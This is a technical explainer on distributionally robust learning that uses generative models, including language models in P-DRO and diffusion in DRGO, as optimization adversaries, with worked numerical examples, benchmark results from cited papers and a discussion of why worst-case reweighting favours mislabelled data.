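# Generative models as adversaries in distributionally robust learning

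## Learning against the worst nearby distribution: the setting and the generative models used

Distributionally robust learning trains a model, such as an image classifier, to perform acceptably on data that differ from its training data. It lowers the model's error on the worst data distribution in a set built around the training examples, whereas ordinary training lowers the average error on the examples themselves. The approach grew out of operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Newer work in machine learning produces the candidate worst cases with a generative model, a network that learns to produce data like its training examples, in the hope that these cases will resemble data that could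 occur in practice.

Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, shows why average error is not enough. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report that an ordinarily trained classifier gets 97.3% of images right on average, but only 62.6% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Their average weights each combination by its share of the training set, and the smallest share is tiny: Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, count 56 images out of 4,795. An error rate of 37% on those 56 would add less than half a percentage point to the overall error.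 (Wang and colleagues quote 74.9% for the worst group under ordinary training, so the size of the failure depends on the training set-up.)

A model can also fail on kinds of data that were missing from its training set. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a crop-mapping model already fine-tuned on about 5,000 satellite samples from the United States. Mean overall accuracy was 0.65 at American sites and 0.40 at European ones. Much of the drop came from image dates that did not match the local growing season. Giving some American samples more weight during training would not add the missing European data.

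### The training problem as a game

Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on an input x with label y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the n training examples:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces that average with a maximum over distributions:

min over θ of { max over Q in U of E_Q ℓ(θ; x, y) }, where U = { Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ }

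E_Q is the expected value when the data follow Q. P is the nominal distribution, usually the training data themselves or a generator fitted to them. U is the ambiguity set, which some papers call the uncertainty set. D measures how far Q lies from P, and ρ is the budget, or the radius if D is a distance. The inner maximization is the search for the worst Q with θ fixed. Researchers describe the problem as a game between the model and an adversary that picks Q, though the adversary is an optimization procedure and need not correspond to a hostile person.

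If U contains the distribution the model is later used on, the inner maximum is an upper bound on the expected loss on that distribution. With a budget of zero, U contains only P, and if P is the empirical distribution of the training data, DRO reduces to ERM.

Some ambiguity sets are defined without a distance. Group DRO, a widely used method, takes all mixtures of a few labelled groups, so the adversary puts its full weight on the group with the highest loss. In the Waterbirds comparison by Jo and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.6% and lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 92.7%. This trade-off is usually welcome when the rare group matters, but it is a poor one when the distribution the adversary chooses will never occur. Practitioners then call the model over-conservative, or pessimistic.

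### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same data:

KL(Q || P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The order of the arguments matters. The exclusive KL is KL(Q || P), with the adversary's distribution first, and the inclusive KL is KL(P || Q), with the nominal distribution first. Sources use the names "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, call the inclusive KL "reverse", while the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls it "forward".

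The Wasserstein distance instead measures movement. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it as the least cost of reshaping one pile of dirt into another. In its simplest form,

W(Q, P) = min over π of E_π ‖x − x′‖,

where π is a transport plan, a joint distribution that states how much mass travels from each point x′ of P to each point x of Q.

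Suppose that data can take only two values, A and B, which lie one unit apart. The table uses natural logarithms.

| P gives A, B | Q gives A, B | Exclusive KL | Inclusive KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.10 | infinite | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.50 |

In the top row a rare value becomes common, as a rare group might after deployment, and all three measures are finite. In the middle row Q gives some probability to B, which lies outside the support of P (the region where P has any probability). This makes the exclusive KL infinite, so no finite budget allows this Q. The inclusive KL is only 0.11 in that row, but it is infinite in the bottom row, where Q gives no probability to some data that P contains. An inclusive budget therefore makes the adversary cover the nominal data but lets it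 place some mass elsewhere, and the inclusive KL doesn't depend on where that mass goes. If B lay ten units from A, both KL values in the middle row would stay the same, while the Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.10 to 1.

When P is a finite training set, an adversary under an exclusive KL budget can only reweight the existing examples, whereas a Wasserstein adversary can create new ones. Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between examples. Jo and colleagues measure it between the internal features of a neural network, not between raw pixels, and assign an infinite distance to any change of label.

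They also tested a shift within a group, which reweighting misses. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and blond men formed the rare group. Among the blond men, they kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. The worst-group accuracy of Group DRO, which only reweights the existing groups, fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. A version that also let the adversary shift examples within each group, under a Wasserstein budget, fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. The shifted examples therefore reduced the loss in accuracy, but more than half of it remained.

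### Three demands on the ambiguity set

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) list what a good ambiguity set must do, and Wen and Yang (2026) give a similar list.

- It must contain the shifts that matter, including new kinds of data where users expect them.
- It must exclude distributions on which no model could do well. Suppose that a set for a two-class problem contains some Q and also a copy of Q with every label swapped. A classifier's error rates on the two add up to 100%, so its worst case is at least 50%, and tossing a coin does as well as any trained model.
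- The inner maximization must be computable, because training has to repeat it, at least approximately, as the model changes.

These demands conflict. A larger budget includes more of the shifts that matter, but also more distributions on which no model could do well. Confining the adversary to reweighting the training examples makes its problem easy, because it only has to choose a finite list of weights, but excludes every new region. A Wasserstein set includes new regions, but the adversary must then search over infinitely many distributions.

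That search is sometimes easier than it looks. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved that under mild assumptions it reduces to a finite convex program, which standard software solves reliably. The result is of limited help for deep networks because, as Wen and Yang point out, the convexity it requires typically fails there. Practitioners then solve an approximation instead, which can let in extra distributions and so make the model more pessimistic. In the method of Jo and colleagues, for example, the adversary may choose any point near an example's internal features, whether or not a real image would produce it. They expect the difference to be small in practice, but concede that the assumption behind this is hard to prove for an arbitrary network.

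### Perturbing one example or choosing a whole distribution

A search around each separate example is also what most people know as adversarial training. An adversarial example is an existing data point with a small change designed to mislead the model. The training problem is

min over θ of E_P { max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x′, y) }

An adversary that perturbs examples individually has a separate allowance ε for each one and cannot change its label or its weight in the average. An adversary that chooses a whole distribution has one budget for all the data. With 100 training images and a Wasserstein budget of 0.1, it can move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged. Under a KL budget, it can make one type of image ten times as common without moving any image.

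The two kinds of adversary coincide under the infinite-order Wasserstein distance, which limits the farthest that any mass travels instead of the average, and so gives each example its own limit again. Jo and colleagues use this distance inside each group and also let the adversary choose the group weights, so their objective includes both kinds of move. Work on adversarial examples mostly guards against deliberate attacks with small changes, though, whereas the worst-case distributions of DRO usually represent new places, populations or conditions.

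### The generators

A generative model learns a distribution from samples and can then produce new ones. It suits DRO because an adversary can search over the generator's finitely many parameters or inputs and still reach data outside the training set. If the generator is good, most of what the adversary finds will look like real data.

Many generators also assign each example a likelihood, which is its probability or probability density under the model. The usual training method maximizes the average log-likelihood of the data. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows, this is the same as minimizing the inclusive KL from the data to the model, because that KL equals the negative average log-likelihood minus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model's parameters. The middle and bottom rows of the table therefore apply to generators too. The penalty is unbounded for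 a generator that omits real data, but almost zero for one that produces a little nonsense alongside good samples.

**Autoregressive language models** learn to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the sentence has probability 0.01. This likelihood can be computed exactly, and the training loss is its negative logarithm, often averaged over the tokens. In this example the loss is 4.6 in total, or about 1.5 per token. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) notes that virtually all large language models follow this design. Sampling is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time.

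**Autoencoders** consist of an encoder, which compresses an input x into a short code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from z. The codes form the latent space. A plain autoencoder's loss measures only the reconstruction error, so it provides no likelihood, and a code picked at random may decode to nothing sensible. A variational autoencoder (VAE) repairs this by giving the codes a known distribution p(z), usually a Gaussian. Its encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x) over codes, and its loss has two terms:

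E_q { −log p(x|z) } + KL( q(z|x) || p(z) )

The left-hand term measures how badly the decoder reconstructs x. The right-hand term keeps the codes close to p(z), so that a code drawn from p(z) usually decodes to something plausible. The sum is an upper bound on −log p(x), and its negative is the evidence lower bound. A VAE thus gives only a bound on the likelihood. Its images also tend to be blurry.

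**Normalizing flows** learn an invertible map f from simple noise z to data x. Because the map runs both ways, a flow can trace any example back to the noise that produces it and compute an exact likelihood:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

The last term corrects for stretching. If f doubles all lengths on a line, it spreads the same probability over twice the space, so the density halves. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood. Every layer must be invertible and have a determinant that is fast to compute, which limits the choice of architecture. Flows have also been hard to scale to high-dimensional data.

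**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise. A fixed forward process mixes a data point x₀ with Gaussian noise ν over many steps, so that at step t

xₜ = √āₜ x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) ν,

where āₜ falls from near 1 to near 0. A network s(xₜ, t) learns to predict the noise, and the training loss is a weighted sum over the steps of the squared error ‖ν − s(xₜ, t)‖². To generate data, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. With suitable weights, the loss bounds the negative log-likelihood up to terms that the network cannot affect, so it plays the same role as the loss of a VAE. It measures how well the network denoises real data, and a low value means that the model covers those data well. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) compares diffusion models with flows and finds them more flexible and typically better in high dimensions, but without a closed-form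 likelihood. They also need many network evaluations for each sample, a cost that grows quickly when an adversary has to draw new samples throughout training.

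## Why an adversary with no model of the data picks implausible worst cases

Distance-based ambiguity sets were themselves developed to avoid implausible worst cases. Early DRO fixed only a few moments of the distribution, such as the mean and variance of demand in Scarf's newsvendor problem. Very different distributions can share those moments. Demand that is always either 80 or 120 units, with equal odds, has the same mean and variance as a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Kuhn and colleagues recount that moment-based sets always include some implausible distributions that ample historical data would rule out, which prompted researchers to build sets from all distributions near the data instead.

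A distance measures only how far the adversary has moved, not which of the nearby distributions could occur. An adversary with an exclusive KL budget therefore tends to concentrate on the worst examples in the training set, including those that are wrong. A Wasserstein adversary can move good examples to places where no real data lie.

### Reweighting follows the loss

Fix the model, and write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities that P and Q give to a labelled example x. The adversary maximizes the expected loss while keeping KL(Q || P) within its budget. The usual way to solve this is to charge a price τ for each unit of KL:

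maximize over q: Σ q(x) ℓ(x) − τ Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ), with Σ q(x) = 1

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every q(x) is the same constant, so ℓ(x) − τ log( q(x) / p(x) ) is also the same for every example. Solving for q gives

q\*(x) = p(x) exp( ℓ(x) / τ ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. A larger budget corresponds to a lower price τ, and so to a stronger tilt.

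Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of 990 training examples and a loss of 5 on each of 10 mislabelled ones. With τ = 1, each ordinary example gets a weight proportional to exp(0.1), or 1.105, and each mislabelled one a weight proportional to exp(5), or 148.4. These add up to 1,094 and 1,484, so the mislabelled 1% of the data gets 58% of the weight, at a KL of 1.97 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms). Other values of τ give the following results.

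| Price τ | Weight on the mislabelled 1% | KL in nats | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 1.0% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 57.6% | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 4.55 | 4.97 |

Even a budget of 0.16 makes the wrong labels count ten times as much as in ordinary training. The formula depends only on the loss and the original probability, so if the ten examples were a correctly labelled rare group on which the model did equally badly, they would receive the same weight. In that case, the user would want them to receive it.

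The factor p(x) is also why reweighting cannot produce an unseen kind of example: where p(x) is zero, so is q\*(x).

Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence lifts that restriction but gives the adversary too much freedom. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) point out in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that a budget of r on the inclusive KL divergence lets the adversary put a share 1 − exp(−r) of its probability on any single point. For r = 0.1, that share is 9.5%. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for every positive budget.

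### Evidence from trained classifiers

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) gave a theoretical reason to doubt the reweighting adversary in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They studied sets based on f-divergences, a family that includes the exclusive KL. Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, which corresponds to a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the adversary can raise the error rate only by shifting weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the highest rate it can reach depends only on the ordinary error rate. The paper proves that the worst-case error rate therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, until the worst case reaches 100%.

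Suppose a group makes up 4% of the data. One classifier gets 3% of all examples wrong, all in that group, so it fails on three quarters of the group. Another gets 4% of all examples wrong, spread evenly across the data. Anyone worried about the group would choose the second classifier, but DRO over individual examples ranks the first higher.

In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the log loss −log p, where p is now the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Hu and colleagues showed that, for binary classifiers, any stationary point of the DRO problem (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. Under a KL budget, the steeper loss is proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), which for the log loss with τ = 1 is 1/p. A label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.01 then has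 a loss of 100 instead of 4.6. Training with the steeper loss still targets the best classifier for the training distribution, but it is much more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL budget of 0.5. They measured the ordinary error rate and the error rate when an adversary reweights whole classes or subcategories. DRO over individual examples had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM in all twelve comparisons, and a higher adversarial error rate in nine. On a letter-recognition task with subcategories, switching from ERM to DRO raised ordinary error from 17.5% to 28.0% and adversarial error from 52.1% to 60.1%. Hu and colleagues suspected that outliers were responsible, but did not test this directly.

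In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 training examples for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They used two DRO methods. One was χ²-DRO, another f-divergence method. The other was CVaR (conditional value at risk), which averages the loss over the worst-fitted fraction of the data. CVaR is milder than the KL tilt because it caps the weight of each example. If it averaged over the worst-fitted 10% of the thousand examples above, the mislabelled ones would get 10% of the weight. Even so, both DRO methods scored below ERM on COMPAS, on average and in the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The DRO loss fell steadily, which suggests that the objective was at fault rather than the optimizer.

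Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. The procedure probably also removed valid examples that were merely hard, which weakens this evidence. A further test is more convincing. When they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and stability.

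Reweighting sometimes works. On the CelebA celebrity photographs, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4%, though average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. Training was also erratic. Across epochs (passes through the data), average accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 under ERM. These results also depended on using group labels in the validation data to choose the best epoch, although the method was supposed to work without group labels.

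### Moving examples breaks the relations between features

A Wasserstein adversary's problem is easier to solve with a price on movement than with a fixed budget. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) takes this approach. If the price applies to the squared distance, the problem splits into a separate search for each training example x, because a transport plan only has to state where each example goes:

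maximize over v: ℓ(v) − |v − x|² / (2γ)

Here v is the new position, and a larger γ makes movement cheaper. Take a single feature and the loss a v²/2, where a is the curvature of the loss. The derivative, a v − (v − x)/γ, is zero at

v = x / (1 − γa),

which is a maximum as long as γa is below 1. Set a = 1. At γ = 0.5 the adversary doubles x, and at γ = 0.9 it multiplies x by ten. At γ = 1 the expression to maximize becomes vx − x²/2, which grows forever as v moves away from zero in the direction of x, so there is no finite worst case. A modest-looking change in one setting thus turns a mild perturbation into an absurd one. The 2017 paper stays on the safe side of this limit. For smooth losses, whose curvature is bounded, it obtains moderate robustness at essentially no computational or statistical cost, enough to defend against imperceptible perturbations. A new hospital or a new country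 is a much larger change.

Returning to a fixed budget doesn't necessarily help. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that if the loss grows faster than linearly, the worst-case expected loss under the simplest Wasserstein distance is infinite for every positive budget. Suppose all the data lie at zero, the loss is v²/2 and the budget is 0.1. The adversary can move one thousandth of the probability a distance of 100, which adds 5 to the expected loss. With the same budget, it can instead move one millionth of the probability a distance of 100,000, which adds 5,000.

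For some linear models, it hardly matters whether the adversary's examples could exist. Li and colleagues use a known result for logistic regression and other linear classifiers with convex losses that grow at most linearly. If the adversary cannot change labels, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the size of the model's weights, so DRO amounts to a standard penalty on large weights. This equality depends on the model being linear.

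Penalizing distance alone also fails to preserve relations between features. Suppose that two features are always equal in the data, perhaps because two sensors record the same temperature, and that the model's loss is v₁²/2, which depends only on the first. Moving the second feature would then increase the penalty without raising the loss, so the adversary moves only the first. At γ = 0.5 it takes the example (1, 1) to (2, 1), a combination that never occurs, and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2. If it had to keep the features equal, the penalty would apply to moving both, and the worst case would be (1.33, 1.33), with a loss of 0.89. Most of the increase in loss therefore comes from making the features unequal. A model trained against (2, 1) gives up accuracy to handle an impossible input.

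*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes the transport cost as a way to allow only a "geometrically plausible shift". The point (2, 1) qualifies in the sense that it is close to the data. But real data follow many rules of this sort, most of which nobody has written down. Unconstrained perturbations can likewise ruin a robot's plan, and an unconstrained designer of game levels can produce levels that no player could finish.

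### Remedies that use no generative adversary

Chan and colleagues attribute the conservatism of DRO to its lack of assumptions about the unknown distribution. If any distribution is possible, there is no basis for deciding that a strange example is an error. Classical robust statistics assumes more, for instance that clean data follow a normal distribution, so it can discard or downweight examples that don't fit. DRO instead emphasizes examples with large losses. Several methods add just enough structure to correct for this without giving the adversary a generative model.

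The method that gives *DORO* its name changes DRO only slightly. In each training batch, it sorts the examples by loss, ignores a fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. With ε = 1%, it would drop exactly the ten mislabelled examples from the thousand. The method raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA. On a collection of online comments, it raised CVaR from 63.9% to 68.0%, compared with 64.6% for ERM. The χ² version gained 0.6 points on CelebA, well within the margin of error.

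The user has to choose ε, and the method is no better than the tilt at distinguishing errors from a rare group. On CelebA, the best ε was about 0.5% of the data, while the smallest group makes up about 0.8%. An ε slightly too large could remove the group that DRO is supposed to protect, and accuracy did fall when Zhai and colleagues raised ε too far. Choosing the final model without group labels also remains unsolved. They tried several rules and found none satisfactory.

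Outliers cause a different problem for the Wasserstein adversary, because they distort the distance itself. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, observe that outliers can make standard Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily worse than the best model in simple regression problems. To prevent this, they use a distance that ignores the fraction ε of the probability that contributes most to it. On its own, this would let the adversary put that fraction anywhere, so they also require the clean data to have a bounded spread around a centre, which they estimate using a method that outliers cannot easily distort.

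The method was tested on linear regression with ten dimensions. In 10% of the examples, the inputs were multiplied by 8 and the outputs by −64, and all outputs were shifted slightly. The excess error (the error beyond that of the best model) was low as long as the method's assumed fraction of outliers was at least the true one. To match the best guarantees efficiently, the user must know roughly how far the clean data have shifted, and either the fraction of outliers or the spread of the clean data. Those guarantees weaken as the dimension d grows, because the bound on the excess error contains the term √(dε), where ε is the fraction of outliers. With 1% outliers, this term is 0.3 for ten features but 5.5 for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values. If the loss depends on only a few combinations of the features, the number of combinations replaces d.

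Li and colleagues object that when the budget shrinks to zero, this method turns into a variant of CVaR. The adversary can use its allowance to ignore the examples that the model fits best, and so keep the outliers. Nietert and colleagues' experiment used a budget of 0.1, so it does not settle this point. Li and colleagues' own method handles corrupted examples and later shifts separately. It estimates the averages needed for training in a way that resists corruption, and guards against later shifts with an ordinary Wasserstein set. The resulting error grows with √ε and does not depend on the dimension, although higher dimensions require more training data. But the proof covers only linear models with convex losses that grow at most linearly. Neither method can detect a broken relation between features. For example, a limit on the spread of the data does not stop the adversary from moving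 (1, 1) to (2, 1).

Known groups constrain the adversary more tightly. Hu and colleagues proposed that the user sort the training data into groups, by class, subcategory, or the time and place of collection, and that the adversary reweight only whole groups. The KL solution is the same tilt as before, applied to each group's average loss, and takes almost no time to compute. Suppose the thousand examples form two groups of 500, and all ten mislabelled examples fall into the same group. Even if the adversary put all its weight on that group, the mislabelled examples would receive only 2% of it.

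In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this worked in eleven of the twelve comparisons, judged by the error rate under the worst reweighting of groups. On the Adult census dataset, with the classes as groups, that rate fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The measure is biased towards the method because it uses the same groups and budget as the training. Even so, the approach has spread to language model training. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the example of DoReMi, which runs group DRO on a small language model to decide how much text from each domain to use when training a larger one.

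But group DRO needs someone to supply the groups, and it offers no protection if they are the wrong ones. In the glasses test that Jo and colleagues ran on CelebA, it lost almost 30 points when the data changed within a group. Small groups are also vulnerable to labeling errors. The rarest Waterbirds group has only 56 images, so five wrong labels would be 9% of the group.

The last remedy does use a generative model, but only to clean the data before the adversary reweights them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply it to recommender systems, which learn from records of which users chose which items, in *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*. They added fake interactions to a dataset of Yelp reviews, equal to 10% of the original data. An existing DRO recommender gave this noise 60% of the total weight, although the noise made up only about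 9% of the enlarged dataset. These numbers are close to those in the worked example. Once noise exceeded 20%, the DRO recommender did worse than the same recommender without DRO.

DRGO first compresses users and items into latent codes with a variational autoencoder designed for graphs. A diffusion model then denoises these codes, which should also remove some of the effect of fake interactions. Next, DRGO sorts the users into clusters and lets the adversary reweight the clusters, with an extra term in the objective that favours even weights. The share of weight on the fake interactions fell from 60% to 7%.

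Diffusion accounts for only part of the improvement. On the Yelp data, recall, the fraction of relevant items that appear in the top 20 recommendations, was 0.0168 for the full system, 0.0140 without diffusion and 0.0141 without the term for even weights. On a food dataset, removing diffusion lowered recall from 0.0497 to 0.0448, while removing the other term lowered it only to 0.0476.

DRGO needs no labels for the noise, but it trains its diffusion model on the same contaminated record as the recommender. Nothing outside that record indicates which interactions are fake, so the model may treat unusual but genuine tastes as noise. The adversary also still chooses only among clusters of existing users, so cleaner codes do not add kinds of users missing from the data.

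## A language model as the adversary for text classifiers (P-DRO)

Michel and colleagues proposed P-DRO (parametric DRO) for text classifiers in 2021. Its adversary is a language model that assigns a probability to every pair of a text and a label, whereas DRGO uses a generative model only to clean the data. The language model learns patterns that many texts share, such as a common word or topic, so it should be less prone than the exponential tilt to single out a few mislabelled examples.

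To include the label, Michel and colleagues put a special token for it in front of the text, and the model then predicts the text one token at a time as usual. Write q_ψ(x, y) for the probability that a language model with parameters ψ gives to text x with label y. The training problem is

min over θ of { max over ψ of E_{q_ψ} ℓ(θ; x, y) }, with KL(q_ψ || p) ≤ ρ,

where p is the true data distribution. Nobody can solve this problem directly for large networks, and most of the method consists of approximations that make it trainable.

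### Training the classifier on weighted real examples

The obvious procedure would be to generate labelled texts from the adversary and train the classifier on them. But the classifier would then have no other source of data, and a run of garbled texts or wrong labels would damage it. P-DRO avoids this with importance sampling, which rewrites the expected loss as an average over real data:

E_{q_ψ} ℓ(θ; x, y) = E_p { q_ψ(x, y) / p(x, y) · ℓ(θ; x, y) }

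Since p is unknown, Michel and colleagues replace it in the ratio with q_ψ0, a copy of the language model that they fit to the training data beforehand. Each real example gets the weight q_ψ / q_ψ0. If a review has 20 tokens and the adversary makes each of them 10% more probable than the copy does, the review's weight is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. The adversary starts out identical to the copy, so every weight is initially 1 and the first training step is the same as in ERM.

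The classifier trains only on examples from the dataset, never on generated text. The adversary therefore cannot add wrong labels, although it can give more weight to those already there. The language model can also be mediocre. If it underestimates a rare word's probability by the same factor before and after the adversary's training, the error cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. The drawback is that the classifier sees no new data, so P-DRO can prepare it for a rare kind of text becoming common, but not for a kind missing from the training set.

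### Fitting the adversary to the classifier's errors

A strict KL limit would require projecting a large network back into the allowed set after each update, which is impractical. P-DRO instead adds a KL penalty with weight τ. If the ratio p / q_ψ0 is treated as a constant, the best response is again the exponential tilt, q\*, which is proportional to p exp(ℓ/τ). The adversary is then trained to minimize KL(q_ψ || q\*).

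This is still difficult, because it means averaging over texts drawn from q_ψ, and gradients estimated from such samples vary widely. It also requires the unknown p. Michel and colleagues therefore reverse the arguments and minimize KL(q\* || q_ψ), which they call "a rather crude approximation". Without the terms that do not depend on ψ, the adversary's loss becomes

−(1/Z) E_p { exp( ℓ(θ; x, y) / τ ) log q_ψ(x, y) }.

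This is the ordinary training loss of a language model, except that each real example is weighted in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). The language model therefore learns to assign higher probability to texts that the classifier gets wrong. It doesn't need to generate text during training, because both networks process only real examples.

The normalizer Z is the average of exp(ℓ/τ) over the data. Computing it exactly would require the classifier's loss on every training example at every step. A single batch gives a poor estimate, especially if a few examples have very large weights, so P-DRO averages over the last few batches. Averaging over too many batches would include outdated losses.

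If the language model could represent any distribution, it would reproduce the tilt, including its tendency to favor bad examples. Any advantage must come from what the model cannot represent or has not yet learned. Suppose, for example, that it can learn only how often each label occurs with one particular word. Of 1,000 reviews, 50 have an unusual combination of word and label, and the classifier has a loss of 3 on each. Another 10 have a usual combination but are ambiguous, with a loss of 5 each. The rest have a loss of 0.1 each. With τ = 1, the weights are as follows.

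| Reviews | Number | Loss | Weight under the tilt | Weight from the simplified language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual combination, clear | 940 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Usual combination, ambiguous | 10 | 5 | 42.1 | 0.75 |
| Unusual combination | 50 | 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The simplified model cannot distinguish ambiguous reviews from clear ones, so it gives both the same weight. It still emphasizes the unusual combination, where the classifier fails in the way a user would want to correct. A real language model can represent far more, so its weights could come much closer to the tilt.

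### Why the game is unstable

P-DRO updates both networks simultaneously, each by one gradient step. A small enough gradient step lowers the loss in ordinary training, but simultaneous steps in a game can lead away from the solution. Suppose one player chooses a to minimize the product ab, while the other chooses b to maximize it. The solution is a = b = 0. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the point (a, b) spirals outwards, and after 100 steps its distance from the solution has grown from 1 to 1.64. For neural networks, there is no general guarantee that training converges, or even that the game has an equilibrium.

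Michel and colleagues tested their approximations on a small problem where they could also train on the original objective. They drew 10,000 points in the plane from two domains, one 50 times as common as the other, with a different class boundary in each. The classifier was a logistic regression, which could not fit both domains perfectly. The adversary was a single Gaussian in which only the mean could change. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs in brackets.

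| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worse domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.66 (0.10) | 49.75 (0.05) |
| Game with no limit on the adversary | 49.97 (0.10) | 49.85 (0.10) |
| Game with a KL limit | 76.63 (9.93) | 58.41 (9.25) |
| P-DRO's adversary loss | 76.97 (0.43) | 64.32 (1.31) |

Without the KL limit, training diverged every time and the classifier did no better than chance. With the limit, training improved, but results still varied greatly between runs. Replacing the adversary's objective with the reversed loss removed most of that variation and added six points in the worse domain. This adversary had only two parameters, so the instability can arise without a large generator.

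### Film reviews with a misleading word

To test P-DRO on real text, Michel and colleagues created BiasedSST by modifying a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. In the training and validation data, they put "so," in front of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. The word is unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, but a classifier can label 95% of these reviews correctly using only this word. The four groups are the combinations of label and whether "so," is present. The two rare groups, negative reviews without "so," and positive reviews with it, each make up about 2.5% of the training data.

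The classifier was a small recurrent network, and the adversary was a six-layer transformer with the same architecture as GPT-2, an early large language model. Michel and colleagues trained the adversary first on Wikipedia text, then on the reviews. They compared P-DRO with the exponential tilt and with group DRO, which was given the true groups.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
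|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.15 | 95.09 |
| DRO over automatically found topics | 5.18 | 95.00 |
| Exponential tilt | 28.11 | 92.45 |
| P-DRO | 34.98 | 84.21 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.71 | 77.91 |

P-DRO's accuracy in the worst group was seven points higher than the tilt's, but its results had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over five runs, and its average accuracy was eight points lower. Only group DRO did better in the worst group than random guessing, which would score 50% in every group. P-DRO and the tilt both still relied heavily on "so,".

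P-DRO's classifier did no worse when the adversary was a weaker language model. Michel and colleagues replaced the transformer, which had a perplexity of 49.8, with a small recurrent network whose perplexity was 227. (A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as unsure of each token as if it were choosing evenly among 50.) With this adversary, P-DRO reached 43.7% in the worst group and 86.6% on average. The improvement could be partly chance, but the result gives no evidence that P-DRO needs a good generator.

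### Choosing which version of the classifier to keep

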